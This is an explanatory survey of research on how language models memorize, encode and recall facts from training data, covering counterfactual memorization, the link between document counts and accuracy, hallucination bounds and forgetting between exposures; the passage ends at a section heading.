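# Why presence in training data does not predict what a language model learned

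## What does it mean for a model to have learned something from its training data?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers build one by gathering an enormous body of writing, called the corpus or training data, and adjusting the network's numbers until it predicts that writing well. Most of the corpus is scraped from the web, with more carefully chosen material added. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model released in 2024 that has 8 billion of these numbers, which fill about 32 gigabytes on disk, and a corpus of about 7 terabytes, more than 200 times as much. The finished model has no copy of the corpus, so it retains anything from a text only as changes to those numbers.

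A text can be in the training corpus without the model learning it, but people often take presence as proof of learning. The difference matters for copyright, privacy and the testing of models, the areas that *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) singles out. A model might reproduce a protected book, reveal someone's personal details, or do well on an exam because the answers were in its corpus, but it might also do none of these things after training on the same texts.

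### How training changes a model

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities.

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example in which a model predicts the word after "So long and thanks for" from a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The training procedure scores the prediction by its cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. The score is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, if the next word in the corpus is "all", and −ln 0.08, or 2.53, if it is "that". Lower scores are better,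 and a model that gave the actual next word a probability of 1 would score 0.

An algorithm called gradient descent then works out which way to change each parameter to lower the score, and moves it a small step that way. If the step raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.50, the cross-entropy falls from 0.82 to 0.69, and the other three words lose a little probability between them. Real training averages the scores over a batch of many passages, makes one update, and goes on to the next batch. An exposure is one occasion on which the model gets an update from a given text or fact.

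Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a longer text is a product, and the log of a product is a sum. In the textbook's example, the word after "all" is "the", with probability 0.77, so the model gives "all the" a probability of 0.44 × 0.77 = 0.34, and a log probability of −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. The product shrinks fast as the text gets longer. A model that gave every token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.44 would produce the whole passage about once in 10<sup>18</sup> attempts. At 0.99 per token, it would succeed about 60% of the time. Reciting a passage takes near-certainty at almost every token, and a model can be quite good at predicting a text without coming close to that.

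Three more terms come up often in this research. The learning rate sets how large a step each update takes. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training. A near-duplicate is a text that differs from another only in small details, such as a date or a comma, so a search for exact matches misses it.

How much a model learns from a single exposure depends on which sentence researchers use to test it. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained checkpoints of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its corpus, and resumed training with invented passages added to the batches. One described a government of Mars under a leader named Zorgon. After every update, they measured the log probability of the key words in several test sentences. It jumped right after the model trained on the passage,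 then fell back as training continued on other text. The jump was largest for a sentence copied from the passage, smaller for a paraphrase of it, and smallest for a statement that combined several of the passage's sentences.

### Four things that "learned" can mean

Any large web corpus must contain the sentence "Dante was born in Florence" many times. A model could have learned that sentence in at least four senses.

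| Sense | What the model can do or holds | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorization | Reproduce a training text word for word, as a result of training on it | Give the opening of a page that contains the sentence and see whether the model continues in the page's exact words |
| Encoded fact | Hold the fact in its parameters in some form, whether or not it can state it | Supply the page up to "was born in", or examine the model's internal activity, and see whether Florence beats other cities |
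| Factual recall | Answer a question about the fact correctly, without tools or supporting text | Ask "Where was Dante born?" |
| Skill | Carry out a procedure on new inputs | Supply an invented person's name and birthplace and ask for a sentence of the same form |

Early work did not separate them. The Dante example comes from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, in which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested models such as BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanked-out words. They counted a model as knowing the fact if it put "Florence" in the blank after "Dante was born in". They also noted that a model that fails with this wording may succeed with another, so a fixed template gives only a lower bound on what the model knows.

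A model can also fill the blank correctly without having learned the fact, so a correct answer can mislead as easily as a wrong one. *E-BERT* (2019) gives the example of a person who correctly names the language of a French actor with a French-sounding name, but then says "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, who was also a French actor. The second answer suggests that the first was a guess from the name. A model could guess Florence for Dante in a similar way, because "Dante" sounds Italian and Florence is one of a handful of Italian cities that English text mentions often. *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?* (2022) found that models of that generation relied more on words that were close to the blank, or that often appeared alongside the answer, than on the words that actually determine it. Asking where Dante died could expose this kind of shortcut. He died in Ravenna,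 so a model that says Florence again may have learned little more than that the two names go together.

Completing "Dante was born in" also doesn't test verbatim memorization. Thousands of writers have presumably written that sentence independently, and a model could do the same. The test needs a longer, more distinctive passage from a particular page.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test whether a model has encoded a fact using only its responses. They give the model the source article, cut off just before the answer, and have it either finish the sentence or answer a question placed at that point. They sample eight responses and count the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable ones are right on either task. For Dante's birthplace, they would give the model the start of his encyclopedia entry and stop just before the birthplace. The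 article gives the model as much help as possible in finding the fact, but it may also help the model guess, so Calderon and colleagues kept only facts they judged hard to guess and did not let the models reason before answering.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) train a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using only the model's internal activity, then test it on facts that were not in the classifier's training data. If the classifier ranked "Florence" above "Rome", "Ravenna" and every other city the model proposed, that would be evidence that the parameters hold the fact, even if the model never gave that answer. On 9% of their questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

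Whether a model passes a test of factual recall depends on how strict the test is. Calderon and colleagues credit a model with knowing a fact only if it passes four questions, two that ask for the birthplace given the person and two that ask for the person given the birthplace. For Dante, the reverse questions would need further detail, since many people were born in Florence. Asking a single question once can mislead, even when it asks for the birthplace given the person. Testers often use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the right answer can be among the improbable outputs, which greedy decoding never produces. It also found that further training that rewarded the model's rare correct answers made them reliable without supplying new facts.

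Testing a model for a skill requires examples it hasn't seen. A model told that an invented person, Ilse Varga, comes from Szeged can write "Ilse Varga was born in Szeged", a sentence that presumably appears nowhere in its training data. It learned the pattern from the Dante sentence and millions like it. Morris and colleagues use the clearer example of arithmetic, where a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum. Skills also depend on training data, but not necessarily on any particular document.

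A model can learn something in one of these senses and not in another. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3, two leading models of 2025, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. A model can also recall a fact but recite none of the pages that state it, since it may have met the fact in a thousand different wordings and no single wording often enough to memorize it. Morris and colleagues trained small models on strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern to generalize, and the models memorized them without gaining any useful skill. The model doing a new sum, by contrast, has a useful skill without having memorized the answer.

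Encoding and recall are partly linked. Calderon and colleagues found that in every model, under 0.5% of facts could be recalled without reasoning but failed their test for encoding. Recall therefore seems to require encoding, at least for facts that are hard to guess, though a model can encode a fact and still fail to recall it.

### Training with the text and without it

All four tests examine the finished model, and none of them shows where an ability came from. To say that a model learned something from its training data is a claim about origin, and supporting it requires knowing what the model would have done if it had not been trained on the text.

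Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this into a definition. For a text x,

mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x).

They measured performance as the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly given all the preceding ones. They averaged over many training runs on different random parts of the corpus so that chance variation in one run would not determine the score. For each of three corpora, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training set of roughly 100 models and absent from that of the other 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document.

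Models trained on an announcement typed entirely in capital letters got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than models that had not seen it, which gave the announcement a score of 0.65. A news report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. A notice about stock options scored only 0.04. A website had generated it from a template, and the corpus contained many similar notices, so models that had never seen the notice could predict it nearly as well as models that had.

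A text can score low for two different reasons. The stock-options notice scores low because every model predicts it well. Some badly garbled texts score low because no model predicts them well, including the models that trained on them. Texts of middling difficulty scored highest.

The Dante sentence would behave like the stock-options notice. If we remove one page that contains it from the corpus and train again, the new model will almost certainly still give Florence as Dante's birthplace. By the counterfactual definition, the original model learned nothing about Dante's birthplace from that page, although it gives the birthplace correctly and the page was in its corpus. If we remove every document that states or implies the fact, the answer may well change. The definition gives clear results only once we specify whether to remove a document, a sentence with its near-duplicates, or a fact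 in all its wordings.

Morris and colleagues wanted a definition that applies to a single trained model without reference to other training runs. They measure how much more a text can be compressed using the model than using a reference model that captures only the general patterns of such text. They count the difference as what the model memorized about that text in particular. Their example is a training item that gives the value of 2<sup>100</sup>. A model that can do arithmetic could have calculated the number, so little of its ability to reproduce the item should count as memorization. Both definitions subtract what the model could have done without training on the text.

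The counterfactual definition remains in use, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), notes that retraining a large model once for every text takes too much computation, so researchers leave out whole groups of texts at a time. Wei and colleagues instead inserted texts. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The two models in each pair were identical except that one was also trained on chosen book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so differences between the groups come from the number of exposures and not from the kind of text. A counterfactual training run is a second run like this, which differs from the first only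 in whether certain text was included.

### Why reproducing a text is not enough

A model can complete a passage word for word without having trained on an exact copy of it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. It completed about 150,000 of these 50-token sequences. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

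For each surviving sequence that they looked up, Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates that the deletion had missed. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the survivors fell to about 1%. These were increasingly sequences like counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that exact stretch. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-copy experiment on a version of OLMo with about a billion parameters. Many of the sequences that this model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different copies.

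Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish completion, in which a model produces the rest of a known text, from extraction, in which the text can also be shown to belong to the training data. They also showed that whether a text belongs can be hard to determine. They took recent articles that the model could not have seen, made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each, for example by replacing every other token with a random one, and trained the model briefly on those versions. The model could then write out the original article, even though an exact search of its training data would not have found it.

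Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, object to the conclusion some readers draw from this, that reproduction is poor evidence of memorization. They argue that a model trained on a near-duplicate did see the content, so near-duplicates should count as part of the corpus. Most of the 40% would then be ordinary memorization that the search for exact copies missed. This seems right about near-duplicates, but we still can't infer that a model learned a document's text from that document just because it reproduced it. The retraining experiment tested that inference, which failed for two sequences in five.

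Cooper and colleagues agree that a match alone doesn't prove that a model memorized a passage, since any capable model will repeat a passage if the prompt contains it and asks for a repetition, whether or not it was in the training corpus. They therefore compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the corpus of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with 5,000 from entries dated after the corpus ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it reproduced the text that followed. It reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the training passages, but the expected rate for passages it had never seen was about 1.8%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictability. It reproduced the next 50 tokens for 37 of the 5,000 training passages and only one of the others, which turned out to be in the corpus after all. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence that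 the model saw the text or a close copy of it.

A text's presence in the corpus is evidence of learning, because OLMo 2 reproduced passages from its corpus far more often than passages from outside it. But it did not reproduce the other 4,963 passages, which were also in the corpus. Cooper and colleagues warn against concluding that it retained nothing of them, because a model can hold a text that a given prompt does not elicit. It might also hold the facts in a passage without the wording. The claim to examine is that a text's presence in the corpus makes it more likely that the model learned something from it, but does not show which contents the model holds, or whether it holds them as wording, an encoded fact, an answer it can give, or part of a skill.

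## How well does the number of mentions predict whether a model can state a fact?

The number of training documents that mention a fact predicts recall well on average, but it is a much weaker guide to whether a model can state any one fact. Over thousands of questions, accuracy rises steadily with this number, and a retraining experiment suggests that the documents cause the increase.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

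The founding study is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023). The long tail is the many facts that each appear in only a few documents.

For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers wanted to know how many training documents contain the answer. Because nobody can read hundreds of gigabytes of text, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to encyclopedia entries, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. Processing 2.1 terabytes from five corpora took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. They ran the same program on two standard sets of questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they then counted the documents that contain both its main entity and its answer, which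 they call the relevant documents.

They then asked several families of models the questions, giving them a few worked examples but no supporting text. The largest model was BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% for questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% for those with about 10,000. Accuracy also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this model was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM, which has 560 million parameters.

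Counts of one entity predicted accuracy less well than counts of both together. The number of documents that mention Dante, with or without Florence, correlates with accuracy, as does the number that mention Florence. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count predicted accuracy. Both counts correlate with accuracy overall because well-known people and places appear in documents with more other entities.

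Questions about obscure facts aren't harder to answer from a text. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models that got a paragraph containing the answer showed the same pattern. The facts could still be harder to learn for some reason other than rarity.

Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of English web pages. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents each had in the corpus and sampled 100 questions from each group. They deleted every document relevant to the sampled questions and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so the deletion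 could lower accuracy only slightly.

This counterfactual training run makes it likely that the relevant documents, as a group, cause the model's correct answers. However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. They also reduced each question's count to zero, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when 10,000 relevant documents become 1,000.

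### Errors in the count

A document can mention two entities without stating the fact that connects them. Kandpal and colleagues took 300 questions from TriviaQA, picked one relevant document at random for each, and read it. Only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question. Another 27% had some useful information, as when a page names the architect of the Chrysler Building but the question also asks about its height. The remaining 40% contained no useful information.

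This matters because the share presumably varies from fact to fact. Dante and Florence appear together in guidebooks, histories of the Renaissance and essays on exile, while an obscure footballer and his home town may appear together only in pages that say he was born there. A hundred documents could therefore contain far more statements of the fact for the footballer than for Dante. If the share were the same for every fact, it would hardly matter, because the trend is over the logarithm of the count, and dividing every count by three moves all the points sideways by the same amount.

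The count also misses documents, because a page may state a fact using a pronoun or a nickname that the linker doesn't recognize. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with a count of zero because they thought the linker had probably failed. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used the same linker in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They had 30,560 pairs of a fact and a name for its subject, but they could use only 4,284 in their analysis of one large corpus, because for the rest the linker had found no mention of the subject under that name.

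Later researchers have mostly used the same shortcut with a different unit of text. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) look at sentences instead of documents, which should exclude many accidental pairings. But they also assume that any sentence containing both entities expresses the fact.

### A forecast from 2023

Kandpal and colleagues also asked how large a model would have to be to do well on the long tail. They plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models on Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line. Extended far enough, the line reached human accuracy at more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, several million times the size of the largest BLOOM. (Their introduction gives a lower figure, one quadrillion, or 10<sup>15</sup>.)

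That forecast is now mainly of historical interest because it assumed that developers would change only the size of their models, and they have since changed the data, the training methods and the way models produce answers. Calderon and colleagues also found that leading models of 2025 had encoded many rare facts that they failed to recall, which a shortage of parameters alone would not explain.

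Their observation that a fact rare in one collection of web text is usually rare in others has held up better. They ranked the TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents in each of the five corpora, and the rankings were nearly the same, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Adding another such collection therefore does little to improve coverage of rare facts.

### Size and frequency in one formula

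*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) combines the two influences in a single equation. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier against online catalogues. Wrong details lowered the reference's score, which they then multiplied by a score for relevance to the topic to get its quality. A quality of 1 means that everything was right and relevant.

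For their main analysis they used 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, from four families: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. The best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log<sub>10</sub> P + 0.46 log<sub>10</sub> S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. For a 70-billion-parameter model and a topic with 10,000 works, the sum in the brackets is −0.62 and the predicted quality is 0.35.

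Because the curve flattens at both ends, the value of a tenfold increase depends on the starting point:

| Quality before | With ten times the parameters | With ten times the scholarly works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

By this formula, matching a tenfold increase in model size would take about 1,650 times as many works on the topic.

Smith and colleagues motivate the equation with superposition, the idea that a network must store more facts than it has independent directions. The facts overlap, so each adds a little noise when the model retrieves another. If the directions are roughly random in a space of N dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√N, or 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. A larger model therefore has less noise, and more mentions give a fact a stronger signal. The model recalls the fact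 when the signal exceeds the noise. Smith and colleagues say the data are consistent with this account but do not rule out others.

The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality across the 384 pairs of a model and a topic. Within single model families it explains 74% to 94%, but each of those fits uses only three to six models. Averaging across topics also makes the fit look better, because differences between topics largely cancel out. Model size alone explains 42% of the variance among the 384 pairs, but 79% of the variance among the 16 models' overall scores. Two models of the same size can also differ on the same topic for reasons the formula leaves out. Smith and colleagues found gaps in quality of up to 0.23 between models with the same number of parameters but different training.

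DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that was not used to fit the formula, provides a rough check. The formula predicts a quality of 0.91 on climate change and 0.56 on rural school dropout. The model scored 0.90 and 0.43, so the prediction was close for the common topic and too high for the rare one. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far below the 2023 forecast, and both require extrapolating well beyond the largest model they tested.

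Smith and colleagues had no access to any of the training corpora, so S counts the works on a topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarship. The table therefore doesn't show the value of ten times as many mentions of a fact. The thousandth paper on a topic mostly adds new facts and repeats few of the old ones, so ten times as many papers may mean much less than ten times as many mentions of any particular paper. The formula probably understates how much repetition helps a model state a single fact. The models also chose which references to give, so a high score shows that a model can name ten real papers on a topic, but not that it could give the details of another one.

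One of their analyses comes closer to individual facts. Papers with many citations presumably appear more often in training data, so small models should recall only the famous ones. The median paper among the references that Llama 3.1 8B got right had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Even on political science, eight of the nine references from the smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

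### A test that found no effect

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2026) tested for an effect of frequency and didn't find one. Models read the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and answered 12 questions about each, then did the same with versions in which invented names, dates and numbers replaced the real ones. They did somewhat worse on the invented versions, which suggests that familiarity helps. If repeated exposure were the reason, the drop should be larger for articles whose names appear more often in the training data. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training corpus is searchable, the researchers compared each article's drop with the average number of times its names appear in that corpus. The correlation was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03.

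This is weak evidence against an effect of frequency on factual recall, because the prompt contained the text with the answer and the models did not have to recall anything. Tighidet and colleagues also deliberately chose famous topics, so there were few rare names to compare with common ones. They averaged name frequency over each article, which means one very common name, such as that of a large country, can dominate the average. Counting names is also cruder than counting documents in which a name and an answer appear together. They conclude only that average name frequency was not a clear predictor in this analysis.

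### The argument from facts seen once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical argument to connect how often a fact appears in training data to the errors a model makes. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement, such as a wrong birthday. Birthdays suit the argument because they follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday in training cannot work it out.

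Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 200 concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the corpus, and the other 800 repeat the birthdays of better-known people. Kalai and colleagues call the share of statements that occur exactly once the singleton rate, which here is 20%. Alan Turing devised a method that uses this share to estimate the chance that the next statement from the same source will concern a person who has not yet appeared. If many people have appeared only once, many more have probably not appeared at all.

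Suppose that people ask the model about birthdays in the same proportions. About a fifth of the questions will be about someone whose birthday is not in its training data. If the model imitates that data, in which writers state birthdays with confidence, it will give a date anyway, and the date will be wrong 364 times out of 365. So it should get about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

Their theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

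error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training data. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and 100 million examples, the second and third terms total about 0.02, so the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ. With the same singleton rate but only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the lower bound is negative and gives no information about the error rate.

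More data may not help, because in many natural distributions a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the sample grows. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point this out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which gave an earlier version of the bound.

The result assumes that facts are arbitrary, so that nothing about one helps with another. It also assumes that each fact has one right answer and one way of writing it, that the training data contains no errors, and that questions come in the same proportions as in training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors and varied wordings in real corpora should make models do worse, so the bound does not depend on those simplifications. The assumption that facts are arbitrary matters more, because it fits birthdays but not facts that a model can guess from a name.

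Calibration matters most, and training on the corpus tends to produce it, because gradient descent tends to make any simple rescaling of the model's probabilities that would lower the cross-entropy. Later training can undo this calibration, for example by teaching the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no such training. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, deliberately miscalibrated models so that they put more probability on well-learned facts, and the models hallucinated less.

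The unavoidable errors in this argument concern people who are missing from the corpus. The facts seen once are used only to estimate how many such people there are, so the bound would hold even if a model remembered all 200 of the rare birthdays perfectly. The theorem gives an error rate for a whole class of facts, not the probability that a model will recall a particular fact it saw once.

### From a good average to a single fact

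The number of relevant documents predicts BLOOM's average accuracy much better than it predicts whether the model will answer a particular question correctly. With about 10 relevant documents, BLOOM still answered a quarter of the questions, and with 10,000 it still missed more than two in five. If half the questions in a set were at each level, with accuracies of 25% and 55%, someone who knew the counts would predict failure for the first half and success for the second, and would be right 65% of the time. Always predicting failure would be right 60% of the time. Knowing the counts therefore improves predictions for individual questions by only five percentage points, even though the model's accuracy more than doubles between the two groups. In this example, the count explains about 9% of the variance in individual outcomes, though it explains all of the difference between the two averages.

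Real data show the same gap. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents in its corpus that contained both the subject and the answer. Across languages, the correlation between the logarithm of the count and the probability of correct recall was 0.93. They then tried to predict whether the model would recall each fact, using the cutoff in each language that best separated the recalled facts from the rest. In English, the best cutoff was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success would have been almost as accurate. Nearly all the errors were among the facts above the cutoff, about 200 of which the model failed to recall.

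These facts are mostly well known, and a test with more rare ones would better show how well the count predicts recall. The other languages had many more rare facts, and in those languages the best cutoffs classified between 60% and 84% of facts correctly. Often, the most common errors were facts that the model recalled even though they fell below the cutoff. Arabic had 209 of these. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common, and a count in one language leaves out mentions in another.

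Even a perfect count of the documents would leave some of this uncertainty. Nishida and colleagues kept the fact the same and changed only the name in the question, for example from "Pelé" to "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". In a first test on Pythia-12B, the model answered one question correctly and the other incorrectly in 23.7% of the pairs. Both questions in a pair were about the same fact, so the number of documents that state it could not have predicted the difference. In their main analysis, how often a person or thing appeared under any name predicted accuracy even after they allowed for how often it appeared under the name in the question, but the partial correlation for Pythia-12B was only 0.14.

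Whether a model can state a fact also depends on the model. Christoph and colleagues trained several models on the same corpus, so each fact had the same number of mentions for all of them. Most of the models did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on rare ones. A high count may therefore be enough to predict that almost any competent model will state a fact correctly, but when the count is low, one model can succeed where another fails.

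The total number of mentions also doesn't show when they occurred during training. *LMEnt* (2025) compared checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart and counted how often each fact appeared between them. In that interval, models learned some facts that appeared one to ten times and forgot others that appeared more than 1,000 times.

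## What happens to a fact between one exposure and the next?

A model starts to lose what it gained from an exposure as soon as training moves on to other text. How much remains when the fact next appears depends on the length of the gap.

### A jump, then a decline

Chang and colleagues followed this process step by step in their experiment. GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about things that don't exist, so the models couldn't already know about them. The researchers inserted 40 of the passages into the training data once, 40 ten times in identical form, and 40 ten times with a new paraphrase each time. The repeats came 100 training steps apart. A step is one update on one batch, which for OLMo holds about 4 million tokens. After 1,000 steps, the researchers stopped inserting passages and trained the models on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps.

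A passage takes several training steps to have its full effect, because each update also uses a fading average of earlier gradients, called momentum. After 50 steps, only about 0.5% of the passage's contribution to that average remains, so Chang and colleagues take the highest log probability in the 50 steps after an exposure as its peak. They define the immediate gain, or effectivity, as that peak minus the log probability just before the exposure.

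Their measure of retention, retainability, is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

The fraction of a fact's gain in log probability that remains at time t is R(t) = (log probability at t − log probability before the first exposure) / (log probability at the last peak − log probability before the first exposure).

Suppose the words "Zorgon's leadership" have a log probability of −8 before the model first trains on the passage, −4 at the last peak and −6 some time later. The model has kept half of its gain, so R is 0.5.

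Each of the ten exposures raises the log probability, which then falls part of the way back over the next 100 steps. The first exposure gives the largest gain, and the later ones give roughly equal gains. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model acquires a fact by accumulating many small gains, each of which it partly loses before the next.

### How fast the gain fades

When Chang and colleagues plotted R against the logarithm of the number of steps, the points lay close to a straight line:

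R(t<sub>1</sub>) − R(t<sub>2</sub>) = a log<sub>10</sub>(t<sub>2</sub>/t<sub>1</sub>).

With each tenfold increase in time, the model loses the same share, a, of the original gain. The paper calls this a power law, but a constant loss per tenfold increase is logarithmic decay. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, a ranged from 0.14 to 0.26, depending on the checkpoint, the type of test sentence and whether the exposures were copies or paraphrases.

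Take the checkpoint that had trained on 500 billion tokens, with identical copies as exposures and sentences from the passage as the test. Here a is 0.25. The paper's appendix says that the line reaches zero at a log token count of 11.02, but doesn't give the base of the logarithm. Only base 10 makes sense. It puts the zero at about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps, whereas a natural logarithm would put it at 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of one batch. The line is then R(t) = 0.25 log<sub>10</sub>(25,000/t), which gives these values:

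| Steps after the last peak | Tokens of other text | Share of the gain left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 billion | 60% |
| 1,000 | 4 billion | 35% |
| 10,000 | 42 billion | 10% |
| 25,000 | 105 billion | 0% |

Most of the loss comes early, and the last two rows are extrapolations, because the measurements stopped after about 1,500 steps.

In a later experiment covering a longer stretch of training, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and inserted 7,814 documents, nearly all of them real. They compared their model with the released one, which had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replaced passages. For each inserted document they also left out a similar one, choosing between the two by coin flip, so that they could subtract any gain that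 came merely from training on similar text.

When a document had appeared once in training, 68% of the peak gain remained 1,000–2,000 updates later, 39% after 4,000–6,000 and 19% after 12,000–16,000. The true shares are lower, because the saved checkpoints recorded the peak about 495 updates late on average. Chang and colleagues' line, started equally late, gives about 72%, 41% and 15% for the same intervals. The two experiments used different models, batch sizes and texts, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the decline continues well beyond 1,500 steps at roughly the rate the line predicts.

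### The learnability threshold

Suppose that a fact appears once every 40,000 training steps and that the gain from each appearance vanishes within 25,000. Each gain is gone before the fact appears again, so training ten times as long would only repeat the cycle. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the interval between appearances beyond which a model can't build up knowledge of a fact. They suggest that many long-tail facts appear at longer intervals than this, which would help explain why models are so bad at stating them.

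We can roughly estimate what happens at shorter gaps by assuming that gains add up and that each fades along the line above. With a gap of 10,000 steps, the previous exposure still contributes 10% of its gain when the fact appears again, the one before it contributes 2%, and older ones contribute nothing. Just after an exposure, the total is therefore 1.12 times a single gain. With a gap of 1,000 steps, the total levels off at about 3.4 times a single gain, and with a gap of 100 steps, at about 28 times. On these assumptions, training for more than 25,000 steps at the same spacing doesn't raise the total further, because older exposures no longer contribute.

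Some evidence supports the assumption that gains add up. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers up to 32 times, and the average gain at the end of training was almost exactly proportional to the number of copies.

The threshold is a hypothesis and has not been measured. Chang and colleagues warn that it may not equal the zero points they extrapolated, and that it probably varies from fact to fact, since related facts and outdated statements in the corpus can also affect what a model learns. They measured only probabilities, so they don't know how large a gain must accumulate before a model can answer a question. A mathematical model in *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) suggests that the boundary is gradual. In it, a pattern's strength shrinks by a fraction d at every step and grows when the pattern appears, which happens with probability p. Retention depends on the ratio of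 (1 − d)ηp to d, where η is the learning rate. Retention declines gradually as p falls, and there is no single gap between exposures at which it stops. In this model too, retention approaches a ceiling as training continues.

### Why some gains last longer

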